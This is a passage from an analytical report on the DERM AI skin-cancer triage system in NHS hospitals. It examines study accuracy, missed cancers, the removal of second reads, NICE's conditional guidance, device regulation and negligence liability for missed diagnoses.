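which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0017. A result of zero is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 600.

Even that limit assumes that someone would have found any cancer present. The second reader agreed with DERM about 1,049 of the 1,783 patients, and those patients went home without a hospital review or a biopsy. Hospital dermatologists discharged another 270 after seeing only pictures. That leaves at most 464 who could have had the biopsy needed to confirm a cancer. Finding no cancers among 464 patients is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 155. Nobody tested whether cancer was rarer among the 1,049 who went home, though it probably was, because DERM and a dermatologist had both judged their lesions harmless.

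Three of the study's six authors were employees of Skin Analytics and the other three were its clinical advisers. The company paid for the study and took part in its design, its analysis and the decision to publish.

### The critique and the reply

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary with the same title as the study, argue that the results do not support using DERM alone. DERM had not assessed 24.7% of the patients, and the original paper did not break down the reasons. If the difficult cases were among them, DERM's results on the rest would overstate its accuracy. The accuracy figures also left out lesions still awaiting a final diagnosis.

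The commentary's most telling evidence is a fall in recorded cancers. The share of patients with a confirmed cancer fell from 15.9% under version A to 8.0% under version B in Birmingham, and from 15.5% to 9.6% in West Suffolk. A software update cannot change how many referred patients have cancer, and a change in referrals would have had to happen at both hospitals at once to explain the fall. Anderson and colleagues suspect that many patients with cancer in the later period were still waiting for a biopsy or a laboratory result. If the true rates had stayed the same, about 460 cancers would be missing from the later records.

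In their *Response* (2024), Thomas, Hyde and colleagues list why DERM did not assess 3,575 patients. The most common reasons were that the lesion was too large for the lens (786), was open or ulcerated (693), or lay under hair, a tattoo or a scar (588). Network or image-quality problems prevented assessment of another 498. All of these patients went to a hospital dermatologist, as DERM's instructions require.

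This largely answers the worry about safety, but it also means the accuracy figures leave out some patients. The hospitals recorded cancer in 1,833 patients, while the accuracy analysis includes only 1,150 cancers. Even allowing for the few patients who did not consent to research, this gap suggests that DERM never assessed the patients who had about a third of the cancers. A hospital that uses DERM still needs dermatologists for those patients.

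Thomas and colleagues accept part of the criticism about missing results. They deny that patients awaiting a biopsy were counted as benign, since the patient totals list them as not discharged. But they agree that missing results could have biased the accuracy figures, particularly in the later period, and that more missed cancers might emerge. They are reassured by version A's high sensitivity, which delays did not affect. That sensitivity only weakly supports removing the second read, because version A's discharges included 12 cancers.

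The second read found no cancers among version B's 1,783 proposed discharges, and delays alone probably do not explain this. At version A's rate, it would have found about 14, or about seven if recorded cancers fell as much in this group as they did overall. Even with seven expected, finding none would be very unlikely. Version B was probably better, although patients whose lesions DERM classified as harmless may also have waited longer than others for a biopsy.

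Anderson and colleagues also object that the specificity figures exclude atypical nevi, which are among the hardest benign lesions to distinguish from melanoma. Version B classified only 78 of the 193 atypical nevi in Birmingham as non-malignant. But counting all 193 as benign would lower Birmingham's specificity only from 73.4% to about 70%.

### A separate evaluation at four sites

The health department commissioned its own evaluation of DERM, covering 9,649 patients at four sites between February 2022 and April 2023. *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, published by NIHR ARC KSS, a state-funded research collaboration in south-east England, reports that second readers overturned 754 (36%) of the proposed discharges. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 41% of those patients. Both figures are close to those from Birmingham.

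The second read found seven cancers among the 754, most of them low-risk basal cell carcinomas. That is about one cancer for every 300 patients DERM had marked for discharge. Most of the evaluation took place after Birmingham and West Suffolk had started using version B. If the other sites switched at about the same time, version B probably missed some of the seven, and its clean record at the first two hospitals was partly luck or incomplete data.

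No discharged patient returned within six months with a cancer that the second reader had missed. Staff and patients found the second read reassuring, and some staff opposed removing it. The evaluation had little data on what happens to patients whose cancers DERM misses.

### The Edge Health comparison

A larger analysis, NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (July 2024), covered 33,693 lesions that DERM had assessed at ten hospital services between April 2022 and January 2024. The consultancy Edge Health, which did the analysis, compared DERM's negative predictive value (NPV) for melanoma with published results for dermatologists.

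DERM's NPV was 99.8%, and the dermatologists' was 98.9% when they examined patients in person. For a fair comparison, Edge Health used only studies with about the same share of melanomas as DERM's data, roughly 2.5%. Two of its 19 in-person studies qualified, with 1,714 lesions between them. In those two studies, 2.7% of lesions were melanomas, so calling every lesion harmless would have given an NPV of 97.3%. An NPV of 98.9% therefore implies that the dermatologists missed about a third or more of the melanomas, which makes their result a weak standard for judging DERM.

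The underlying counts are more useful than the NPV. Of 835 melanomas, DERM labelled 776 as melanoma and 19 as something else that needed review. It did not flag the other 40 (4.8%). These included 17 melanomas in situ and eight cases of lentigo maligna, a slow-growing early form, but also ten superficial spreading melanomas and one nodular melanoma, a type that can grow quickly. Dermatologists were still reviewing every lesion that DERM called benign, which is probably how most of the 40 were found.

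These results also make version B's early record look unusually good. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, it had labelled all 76 melanomas correctly. If it labelled 92.9% of melanomas correctly, as in Edge Health's data, the chance of labelling all 76 correctly would be less than 1 in 200. Late biopsy results, differences between hospitals and later software updates could each explain part of the difference.

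Edge Health also found 106 lesions, apparently all confirmed melanomas, that DERM had labelled melanoma but hospital dermatologists had judged benign from the pictures. All 106 were eventually biopsied, though some patients waited longer than they should have. Four had been marked for discharge and were seen only because they had another suspicious lesion. DERM's warning may have helped some of these patients. The finding also casts doubt on the reference standard for the rest of the data, because most of the "benign" labels rest on the same kind of judgement from pictures.

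Edge Health suggests a negative predictive value (NPV) of 99% for melanoma as a safety standard for AI. That would be far too lenient. DERM gave 26,944 lesions a label other than melanoma, and an NPV of 99% would allow 269 of them to be melanomas. A system could therefore meet the standard while missing nearly a third of the 835 melanomas.

### Surveillance figures to late 2025

Makers of medical devices must keep monitoring them after they go on sale, which regulators call post-market surveillance. In a 2026 poster from Vienna, Skin Analytics reported on 150,854 patients seen at 31 services between December 2023 and November 2025. DERM assessed 116,419 lesions. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

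| Diagnosis | Lesions | Sensitivity | Missed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, including in situ | 1,889 | 96.9% | 59 |
| Invasive melanoma only | 1,041 | 98.1% | 20 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98.1% | 44 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 97.9% | 114 |
| Precancerous lesions | 2,651 | 94.6% | 143 |

All of these figures exceed Skin Analytics' published targets of 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma. The samples are also large enough to rule out poor performance on the cancers that doctors found. For the 1,041 invasive melanomas, the confidence interval for sensitivity is 97.1% to 98.8%.

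Doctors may not have found every cancer, which would make DERM's sensitivity look higher than it was. About 26,000 of the lesions, or 22.5%, had no known outcome. If one in 200 of those was a cancer that DERM had cleared, its sensitivity for all skin cancers would drop from about 98% to below 97%. According to the poster, every lesion had a second read "to avoid verification bias". This reduces the bias but does not remove it, because most of the lesions that DERM cleared had no biopsy.

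DERM's specificity depended heavily on how doctors had established that a lesion was benign. It cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists had judged benign without a biopsy, but only 23.7% of those that pathologists had found benign. DERM tends to flag the same lesions that dermatologists find suspicious. Skin Analytics concludes that relying on DERM could avoid nearly one in four unnecessary biopsies.

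Judging by the width of the confidence interval, the 23.7% comes from roughly 10,000 benign lesions, so DERM had cleared about 2,400 of them. The same biopsies also confirmed about 200 cancers that DERM had missed. If DERM had labelled most of those benign, about one in 13 of the lesions that it cleared and doctors biopsied anyway was cancer. Few dermatologists would skip a biopsy at that level of risk. If hospitals stopped biopsying the lesions that DERM cleared, they would avoid many needless wounds, but they would also send most of the 200 patients home with undiagnosed cancer.

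All six of the poster's authors work for Skin Analytics.

### Discharge without a second read

In December 2024 the dermatology service at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London stopped requiring a second read of DERM's results for most patients. Patients with darker skin still get a consultant's opinion. *AI03 Steps Towards Safely Deploying the World’s First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Zaman, Fearfield and Thomas) reports that the service has used DERM for 10,737 cases, with 97.3% sensitivity for skin cancer and 74.0% specificity for benign lesions. These figures appear to include the two years before the change, when second readers could still find what DERM had missed.

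The Vienna poster cannot fill this gap because it covers only lesions that had a second read, so patients discharged on DERM's result alone should not be in it. The surveillance figures therefore measure how DERM performs when a dermatologist checks its discharges, but hospitals are using them to decide whether they need that check.

Removing the second read may add less capacity than it seems to. Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI* gives modelled discharge rates for Chelsea and Westminster. Dermatologists working from pictures alone would discharge 37% of patients. DERM with a second read would raise this to 49%, and DERM without one to 54%. Hospital dermatologists would account for 18 points of that 54%. Of the 17-point increase, 12 points would come from adding DERM with a second read and five from removing that read. The larger saving is in the reader's time. The health department's evaluation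 estimated that DERM in hospitals returned £1.70 for every pound spent, which could rise to £2.00 without the second read.

According to Skin Analytics' *From Pilot to Autonomous AI*, health services in Suffolk and north-east Essex, including West Suffolk, have also moved to autonomous use.

### The South East rollout

The largest expansion began in autumn 2026. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England are introducing DERM under a three-year programme covering 9 million people. Twenty-five trusts in England were already using it. Skin Analytics expects the region to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first outpatient appointment, though the announcement also gives a figure of up to 40%. The company estimates that this would free 13,500 hours of consultants' time a year.

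As a rough estimate, the South East receives about 100,000 referrals a year if it has its proportional share of England's total. Discharging a third of these patients would mean about 34,000 discharges. Skin Analytics reports an NPV of 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma. If those figures held for every discharged patient, the region would discharge about 170 people with skin cancer each year, including about 34 with melanoma.

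Dermatologists would also miss some of these cancers. In their reply to Anderson's team, Thomas and colleagues cite a review in which dermatologists working from pictures caught 94.9% of skin cancers. The net increase in missed cancers from using DERM would therefore be less than 170, and dermatologists alone could even miss more than DERM. The published data cannot settle which would miss more, because no study has compared the two on enough cancers with a reliable check on the patients both would discharge. The trial DERM-005 came closest, with 67 cancers.

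### How missed cancers come to light

While a hospital has a second reader check the AI's decisions to discharge patients, it can discover a missed cancer within weeks. The second reader overturns the discharge, a dermatologist orders a biopsy and a pathologist makes the diagnosis. Once the hospital drops this check, it usually discovers a missed cancer only if the patient comes back.

Edge Health found that patients had returned with 24 lesions after assessment by DERM and discharge by a dermatologist. Eleven of the lesions were cancers by then: six basal cell carcinomas, four squamous cell carcinomas and one melanoma. The patients returned after 16 months on average. Edge Health's data covered only 21 months, so many patients had less than 16 months in which to return, and the true average delay may be longer.

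Both earlier studies used a much shorter window. Thomas and colleagues counted a returning patient as a missed cancer only if the patient came back within six months of discharge, and the health department's evaluation looked for returns within the same period. In Birmingham, four lesions had come through the service twice before July 2021 and proved to be cancer the second time, but a six-month window would have caught only one of them. DERM alone had discharged none of the four, because it had either flagged each lesion or not assessed it.

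Follow-up can also miss discharged patients who later return. In 2018, 37% of skin cancers in England were diagnosed outside the urgent pathway, for example after a routine referral. A hospital that searches only its urgent referrals would miss those patients, as would a company that sees only the cases its own software assessed. Matching all discharged patients against the national cancer registry would be more reliable, but it would still find a cancer only after someone had diagnosed it.

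When a cancer is found at a later visit, it can be hard to tell whether DERM made a mistake at the first. Skin Analytics asks three dermatologists and an AI specialist to review the pictures and the pathology report, and to judge whether the cancer was already there at the first visit. In some cases it may not have been. Seven of the lesions in Edge Health's data were biopsied at both visits, and the first biopsy had suggested they were benign.

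Hospitals can look for missed cancers sooner. One hospital that Edge Health interviewed planned to text patients six months after discharge to ask whether they still had concerns. At another, dermatologists review images of every lesion DERM classifies as benign. Edge Health proposes regular audits, in which dermatologists treat a sample of cleared lesions as if DERM had flagged them. If the negative predictive value for melanoma fell from 99.8% to 99%, an audit of 550 lesions would have about an 80% chance of finding at least four melanomas. Finding that many would be a clear warning, because the chance of it is under 3% when the value is 99.8%.

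A large hospital can afford an audit of that size, but the audit can find only the melanomas that the auditors recognise or decide to biopsy. The others will probably take a long time to be found. If patients in the South East return as slowly as those in Edge Health's data, someone wrongly discharged in November 2026 would typically come back in about March 2028. Most patients wrongly discharged in the programme's final year would return after it had ended.

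## What deferral requires of a clinic and of the law

English hospitals use DERM under conditional guidance that NICE published in May 2025 and updated in March 2026. Device regulators decide whether a company may sell such a system, and NICE advises whether the health service should use it. In England, negligence law rather than either body determines who is liable to a patient whose cancer the system missed, and the courts have barely begun to apply that law to AI.

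### Three years of conditional use

NICE allows teledermatology services to use DERM for three years on adults urgently referred with suspected skin cancer, provided that Skin Analytics collects further evidence and DERM meets NHS England's standards for digital products. To reduce the risk of missed cancers, NICE says a health professional should review the results of people with black or brown skin, and hospitals should monitor DERM's accuracy. Hospitals should also extend professional review to other patients "when necessary", which NICE does not define.

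NICE's draft guidance had recommended more research first. In comments published in the *Diagnostics Consultation Document*, NHS England asked instead for conditional use, with informed consent, a human review while each hospital introduces the tool, and mandatory data collection. It said an "uncontrolled rollout" of autonomous DERM would be inappropriate. The British Association of Dermatologists warned that NICE risked proposing a model of care without thoroughly evaluating its effect on the whole patient pathway.

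Under the evidence plan, Skin Analytics must provide data on two things before NICE can recommend routine use of DERM. These are its effect on workload, costs and waiting, compared with teledermatology alone, and its accuracy on the two darkest Fitzpatrick skin types. NICE suggests comparing hospitals that use DERM with similar ones that do not, or comparing the same hospital before and after it adopts DERM. Since March 2026, NICE has asked for data on DERM both with and without a professional review. It can withdraw the guidance if the data are late or unlikely to answer the plan's questions.

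Skin Analytics depends on hospitals for much of this. NHS England wants hospitals to collect the data with the company, but Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says that only the company is obliged to do so and that hospitals can choose whether to take part. It also describes NICE's safeguards as guidance that each hospital can consider locally.

Evidence on dark skin will take a long time to collect. According to NICE, under 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people. Skin Analytics' surveillance data for the two years to late 2025 contained about 9,600 skin cancers, so perhaps 48 were in these groups. Even if DERM had caught all 48, its true miss rate could be as high as 6%. The review that NICE recommends adds little work, because Skin Analytics says it affects only 2–4% of patients. But it is not a complete safeguard, since dermatologists in Groh's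 experiment were also less accurate on dark skin.

The three years end in about May 2028, and NICE advises hospitals to allow for a change in its recommendation when they negotiate contracts. The South East's three-year programme began in autumn 2026, so it will run past that date. In its ten-year health plan, as Skin Analytics quotes it, the government expects AI triage to be standard in dermatology by 2028 to 2029, subject to NICE's approval.

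### What a second read gains and costs

NICE's external reviewers used Edge Health's data to estimate that a professional review could raise DERM's sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Of every 100 cancers, DERM alone would miss five, and the reviewer would catch about three of those.

The reviewers come from the workforce that DERM is supposed to relieve. According to a 2021 report cited by NICE, the English health service had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies. NHS England told NICE that a second read "may not be more efficient" than an ordinary teledermatology clinic, and that only automated AI could really reduce the work of first assessments.

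Skin Analytics estimates that a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals would save the equivalent of 900 dermatologist appointments, and about £60,000, by dropping the second read. At the company's price of £17 each, £60,000 pays for about 3,500 second reads. If 6% of the 10,000 patients have cancer and DERM assesses them all, dermatologists doing those reads would find 18 extra cancers, or one for every 50 appointments and £3,300. But DERM cannot assess some patients, and in Birmingham and West Suffolk those patients seem to have had about a third of the cancers. If the same is true at this hospital, the dermatologists would find 12 extra cancers, or one for about every 75 appointments and £5,000.

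Whether the second read is worthwhile depends on how dermatologists would otherwise spend the time. Skin Analytics told NICE that one in three melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas is on a non-urgent pathway, where patients can wait up to a year. Giving the 900 appointments to patients on that pathway would find as many cancers as the second read only if 1.3% to 2% of them had one. In its plan, NICE asks for data on workload and, ideally, waiting times, but not for the number of cancers found on routine lists.

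As a compromise, NHS England recommends that a new site consider starting with a second read. The site can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices", but people with black or brown skin should keep the second read for the full three years. A few hundred second reads would show whether staff take usable photographs and apply the exclusion rules, but they would probably include only one or two missed cancers, too few to establish how sensitive DERM is at that hospital.

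### What patients and clinicians said

In interviews for an evaluation cited by NICE, 21 people who had been offered an assessment with DERM said they were very satisfied, mainly because it was quick, though some accepted the AI only because a professional also reviewed the result. Across the evidence NICE considered, many patients wanted a face-to-face appointment as well. The committee's lay members shared that preference. They also worried that patients cleared by AI alone might not trust the result and would go back to their family doctor, which would use up some of the time saved.

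The same evaluation included interviews with 18 health professionals, who were willing to give up the second read eventually if enough data supported doing so. Some clinicians feared that DERM would label too many low-risk lesions as dangerous, leading to more biopsies. A clinician at a hospital in rural East Anglia reported four known missed cancers among almost 9,000 cases. The hospital's dermatologists investigated each one, and in September 2024 they stopped giving second reads to lesions that DERM classified as benign.

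Clinical experts also pointed out that DERM recognises only a few kinds of benign lesion and does not diagnose inflammatory conditions. A dermatologist who rules out cancer can often diagnose and treat the patient's actual condition at the same appointment. A patient whom DERM clears may instead join the routine queue, so extra work elsewhere could offset part of the saving on the urgent pathway.

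### Working requirements for a clinic

The official documents and the evidence on missed cancers support the following requirements for a clinic that lets software clear patients.

1. Check each lesion's eligibility and the quality of its picture before relying on the result. NICE notes that DERM needs high-quality photographs from trained staff. Its published accuracy applies to eligible lesions with usable pictures, so nobody knows how reliable a "benign" result is outside those limits.

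2. Send every lesion that the software cannot assess to a dermatologist. *Quality Standards for Teledermatology* calls for a route to a further specialist opinion whenever a remote consultation has not answered the clinical question. In the studies that NICE reviewed, between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions were unsuitable for DERM, so this is a large part of the clinic's work.

3. Provide enough reviewers, with enough time to examine and act on the cases they receive. An early warning does not help a patient who then waits weeks for a dermatologist. In 2023/24, about 120,000 people on the urgent pathway did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within the 28-day standard. Hurried reviewers may also be more prone to automation bias.

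4. Give the reviewer the patient's history, good pictures of the lesion and surrounding skin, and the power to call the patient in. A reviewer who sees only the picture that misled the software may make the same mistake. Seeing the patient also allows a full skin examination, which can reveal other lesions, although experts told NICE that staff shortages currently make this impractical.

5. Obtain informed consent and record it. Patients need to know the waiting times and accuracy of both the AI and the alternatives if they are to make a real choice. NHS England has written template forms and leaflets. NHS Resolution's *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* adds that data-protection rules on automated decisions may also apply.

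6. Tell discharged patients to watch the lesion and come back if it changes or worries them. After an autonomous discharge, the patient is often the only person in a position to notice a missed cancer. The advice should also explain how to get help for a troublesome lesion that is not cancer.

7. Audit the results regularly and record which version of the software produced them. NHS England points out that DERM changes in separate releases, which allows a hospital to compare accuracy before and after each update. NICE suggests that the company track how often clinicians disagree with DERM, to detect automation bias. A falling rate could also mean that the software had improved, so some auditors should judge the lesions without seeing its answer.

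8. Link discharged patients to later pathology results, including those from other hospitals. Skin Analytics cuts its price from £38.20 to £35.90 per referral, including the hospital's own review, if the hospital shares biopsy results. But those biopsies come mostly from lesions that DERM flagged. NICE's plan also suggests using the national cancer registry.

### Device law in Europe and Britain

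European law divides medical devices by risk into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and a device needs a CE mark before its maker can sell it. DERM received a Class III mark in February 2025. Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system* calls DERM the first AI with legal authority to make clinical decisions on skin cancer without oversight. The mark lets the company sell DERM for that purpose, but it neither obliges a hospital to drop its second read nor protects the hospital from claims.

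DERM also has a British UKCA mark in Class IIa. Skin Analytics' *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS FT pioneers autonomous AI dermatology* reports that in February 2024 NHS England accepted either mark for autonomous diagnostic devices. This allowed the hospital to stop requiring second reads in December 2024, two months before DERM received its Class III mark.

A newer product, DERM Zero, also has a Class III mark. HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* reports that it works on an ordinary smartphone without a dermoscope or a hospital appointment. The hospital results for DERM came from dermoscopic images, so they do not show how accurate DERM Zero is.

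Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, will also require makers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop them. The required oversight depends on the system's risk, autonomy and setting, and a person does not have to approve every result. A clinic that audited an autonomous system and could switch it off might therefore comply without having a doctor review each case, but regulators have not yet tested this.

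The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new date for high-risk AI embedded in products is 2 August 2028. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices in that category, whose previous deadline was August 2027. The Act does not govern hospitals in England, but a British company must follow it to sell in the EU.

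Britain may introduce its own rules for AI in healthcare. In September 2026, a national commission set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British device regulator, published its recommendations. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes staged authorisation, in which a new system would work under close supervision before receiving wider permission. The commission also recommends continuous monitoring, a public way to look up safety problems, and stronger enforcement powers.

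HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* also reports recommendations that contracts state which risks the maker and the hospital each control, and that patients have access to redress after substandard care. The government promised to respond formally at a later date. For now, a hospital's obligations come from existing device law, its contracts, NICE's guidance and the general law of negligence.

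### The American rule on image analysis

In the United States, software that analyses a medical image counts as a medical device even if a doctor makes every decision. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the first criterion excludes anything intended to process or analyse a medical image. A skin-lesion classifier therefore cannot qualify for the exemption, though a program that only displays treatment guidelines might.

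The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Chen (2026), in *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software*, reports that the FDA issued a version on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January. The revision makes little difference to classifiers. Bill Lotter of Harvard Medical School told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that tools that analyse images directly are still devices.

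The exemption also excludes software that analyses a signal from a measuring instrument, so it does not cover DermaSensor, which measures how skin scatters light. The FDA authorised DermaSensor in January 2024 for doctors who are not dermatologists to use on lesions they already find suspicious. They must combine its result with their own examination and may not diagnose from it alone. DermaSensor's role is therefore advisory, whereas DERM is permitted to discharge patients in Europe.

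The device has since also received a European CE mark. Industrial News' *DermaSensor secures CE mark for detection device* reports that it is a class IIb device, one class below DERM, and that it informs a professional's decision about referral or biopsy.

American hospitals may be slow to use autonomous systems even where regulators allow them. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) reports that many health systems are uneasy about reducing human involvement to little or none, partly because legal liability is unclear.

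### Who answers for a missed cancer

Under the Bolam test, English courts judge a doctor's care by whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support what the doctor did. A later case, Bolitho, added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, published a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. The statement is not binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The law firm Clyde & Co expects Bolam to remain the central test (*UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026).

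The table applies these principles to a patient treated by an English hospital. No court has yet ruled on the arrangements it describes.

| Arrangement | Likely target of the claim | Main question for the court |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises a doctor | The hospital, as the doctor's employer | Did the doctor use reasonable judgement in following or rejecting the advice? |
| Second read | The hospital, even if the reader works with the AI company | Would a responsible reader with proper information have agreed to the discharge? |
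| Autonomous discharge | The hospital, and possibly the maker | Did the hospital choose, use and monitor the system with reasonable care? |

The hospital appears in every row because an NHS trust has a non-delegable duty to its patients, which means it remains responsible for their care even if it gives part of the work to someone else. Clyde & Co say that a trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the AI was defective. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, thinks patients are far more likely to sue the hospital than the AI's maker. NHS Resolution's indemnity schemes cover clinical care that uses AI.

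A doctor who receives AI advice still has to exercise judgement. Clyde & Co warn that a clinician who does not understand the tool, or does not properly oversee its output, risks a finding of negligence. Ignoring a good tool may also carry a risk. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who could face criticism for not using an AI that finds tumours effectively.

A second read lets the hospital show that a qualified person checked the discharge, but this helps its defence only if the check was a real one. A reader with poor pictures and a few seconds per case may be unable to exercise reasonable care, and the hospital would have to explain why it organised the work that way. The national commission recognised that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong. According to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*,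 Medical Protection, which represents doctors in such disputes, agreed that doctors should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage, but was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendation on product liability law.

Autonomous discharge could leave a patient with a missed melanoma unable to win a claim. NICE cites a sensitivity of 95% for melanoma, so DERM can be expected to miss about five melanomas in every 100 while working normally. DERM cannot itself be negligent, because software has no legal personality. If the hospital had followed NICE's guidance and applied every exclusion rule, it could argue that it took reasonable care, much as Clyde & Co expect a clinician to argue after reasonably relying on a wrong result. If the court agreed, the negligence claim would fail.

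That defence is less certain because NHS Resolution advises clinicians always to check an AI's result before making a clinical decision, and to treat AI as support for their judgement "unless explicitly authorised otherwise". DERM's Class III mark may count as such an authorisation, but courts have not decided this.

Even after proving negligence, a patient must show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. If the complaint is that nobody reviewed DERM's discharge, the hospital might answer that a dermatologist would have missed the cancer too. NICE's estimate implies that a reviewer catches about three in five of the cancers DERM misses, which is just above the "more likely than not" standard. But a court would look at the particular lesion, and the patient would still have to show that the delay made the outcome worse.

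The patient could also sue the maker for supplying a defective product, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software. Clyde & Co suggest that AI built into radiology equipment might count as a product, while a chatbot might not. DERM is software that hospitals use through an online platform, so it is doubtful whether it counts. Even if it does, one missed melanoma would not prove a defect in a device sold with a stated sensitivity below 100%. Medical Protection notes that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing these rules and planned a consultation for the second half of 2026.

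The EU has scrapped its proposed AI Liability Directive, as Ashurst's *AI* reports. But its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt that directive into national law. In the United States, Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* reports that defendants may blame one another and may already have shifted liability among themselves by contract. Experts cited by Harvard Medical School recommend that clinicians stay legally responsible for decisions and that AI companies accept part of the liability if their tools cause harm.

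English hospitals can settle some of this in advance through their contracts. NHS Resolution advises them to require a tool's maker to carry enough indemnity cover and to agree how the hospital would recover its costs after a claim. It also advises them to record which version of the tool they used and why staff followed or overrode it. Edge Health's returning patients came back after 16 months on average, by which time a hospital may be running newer software. Without those records, it could struggle to establish how the original decision was made.
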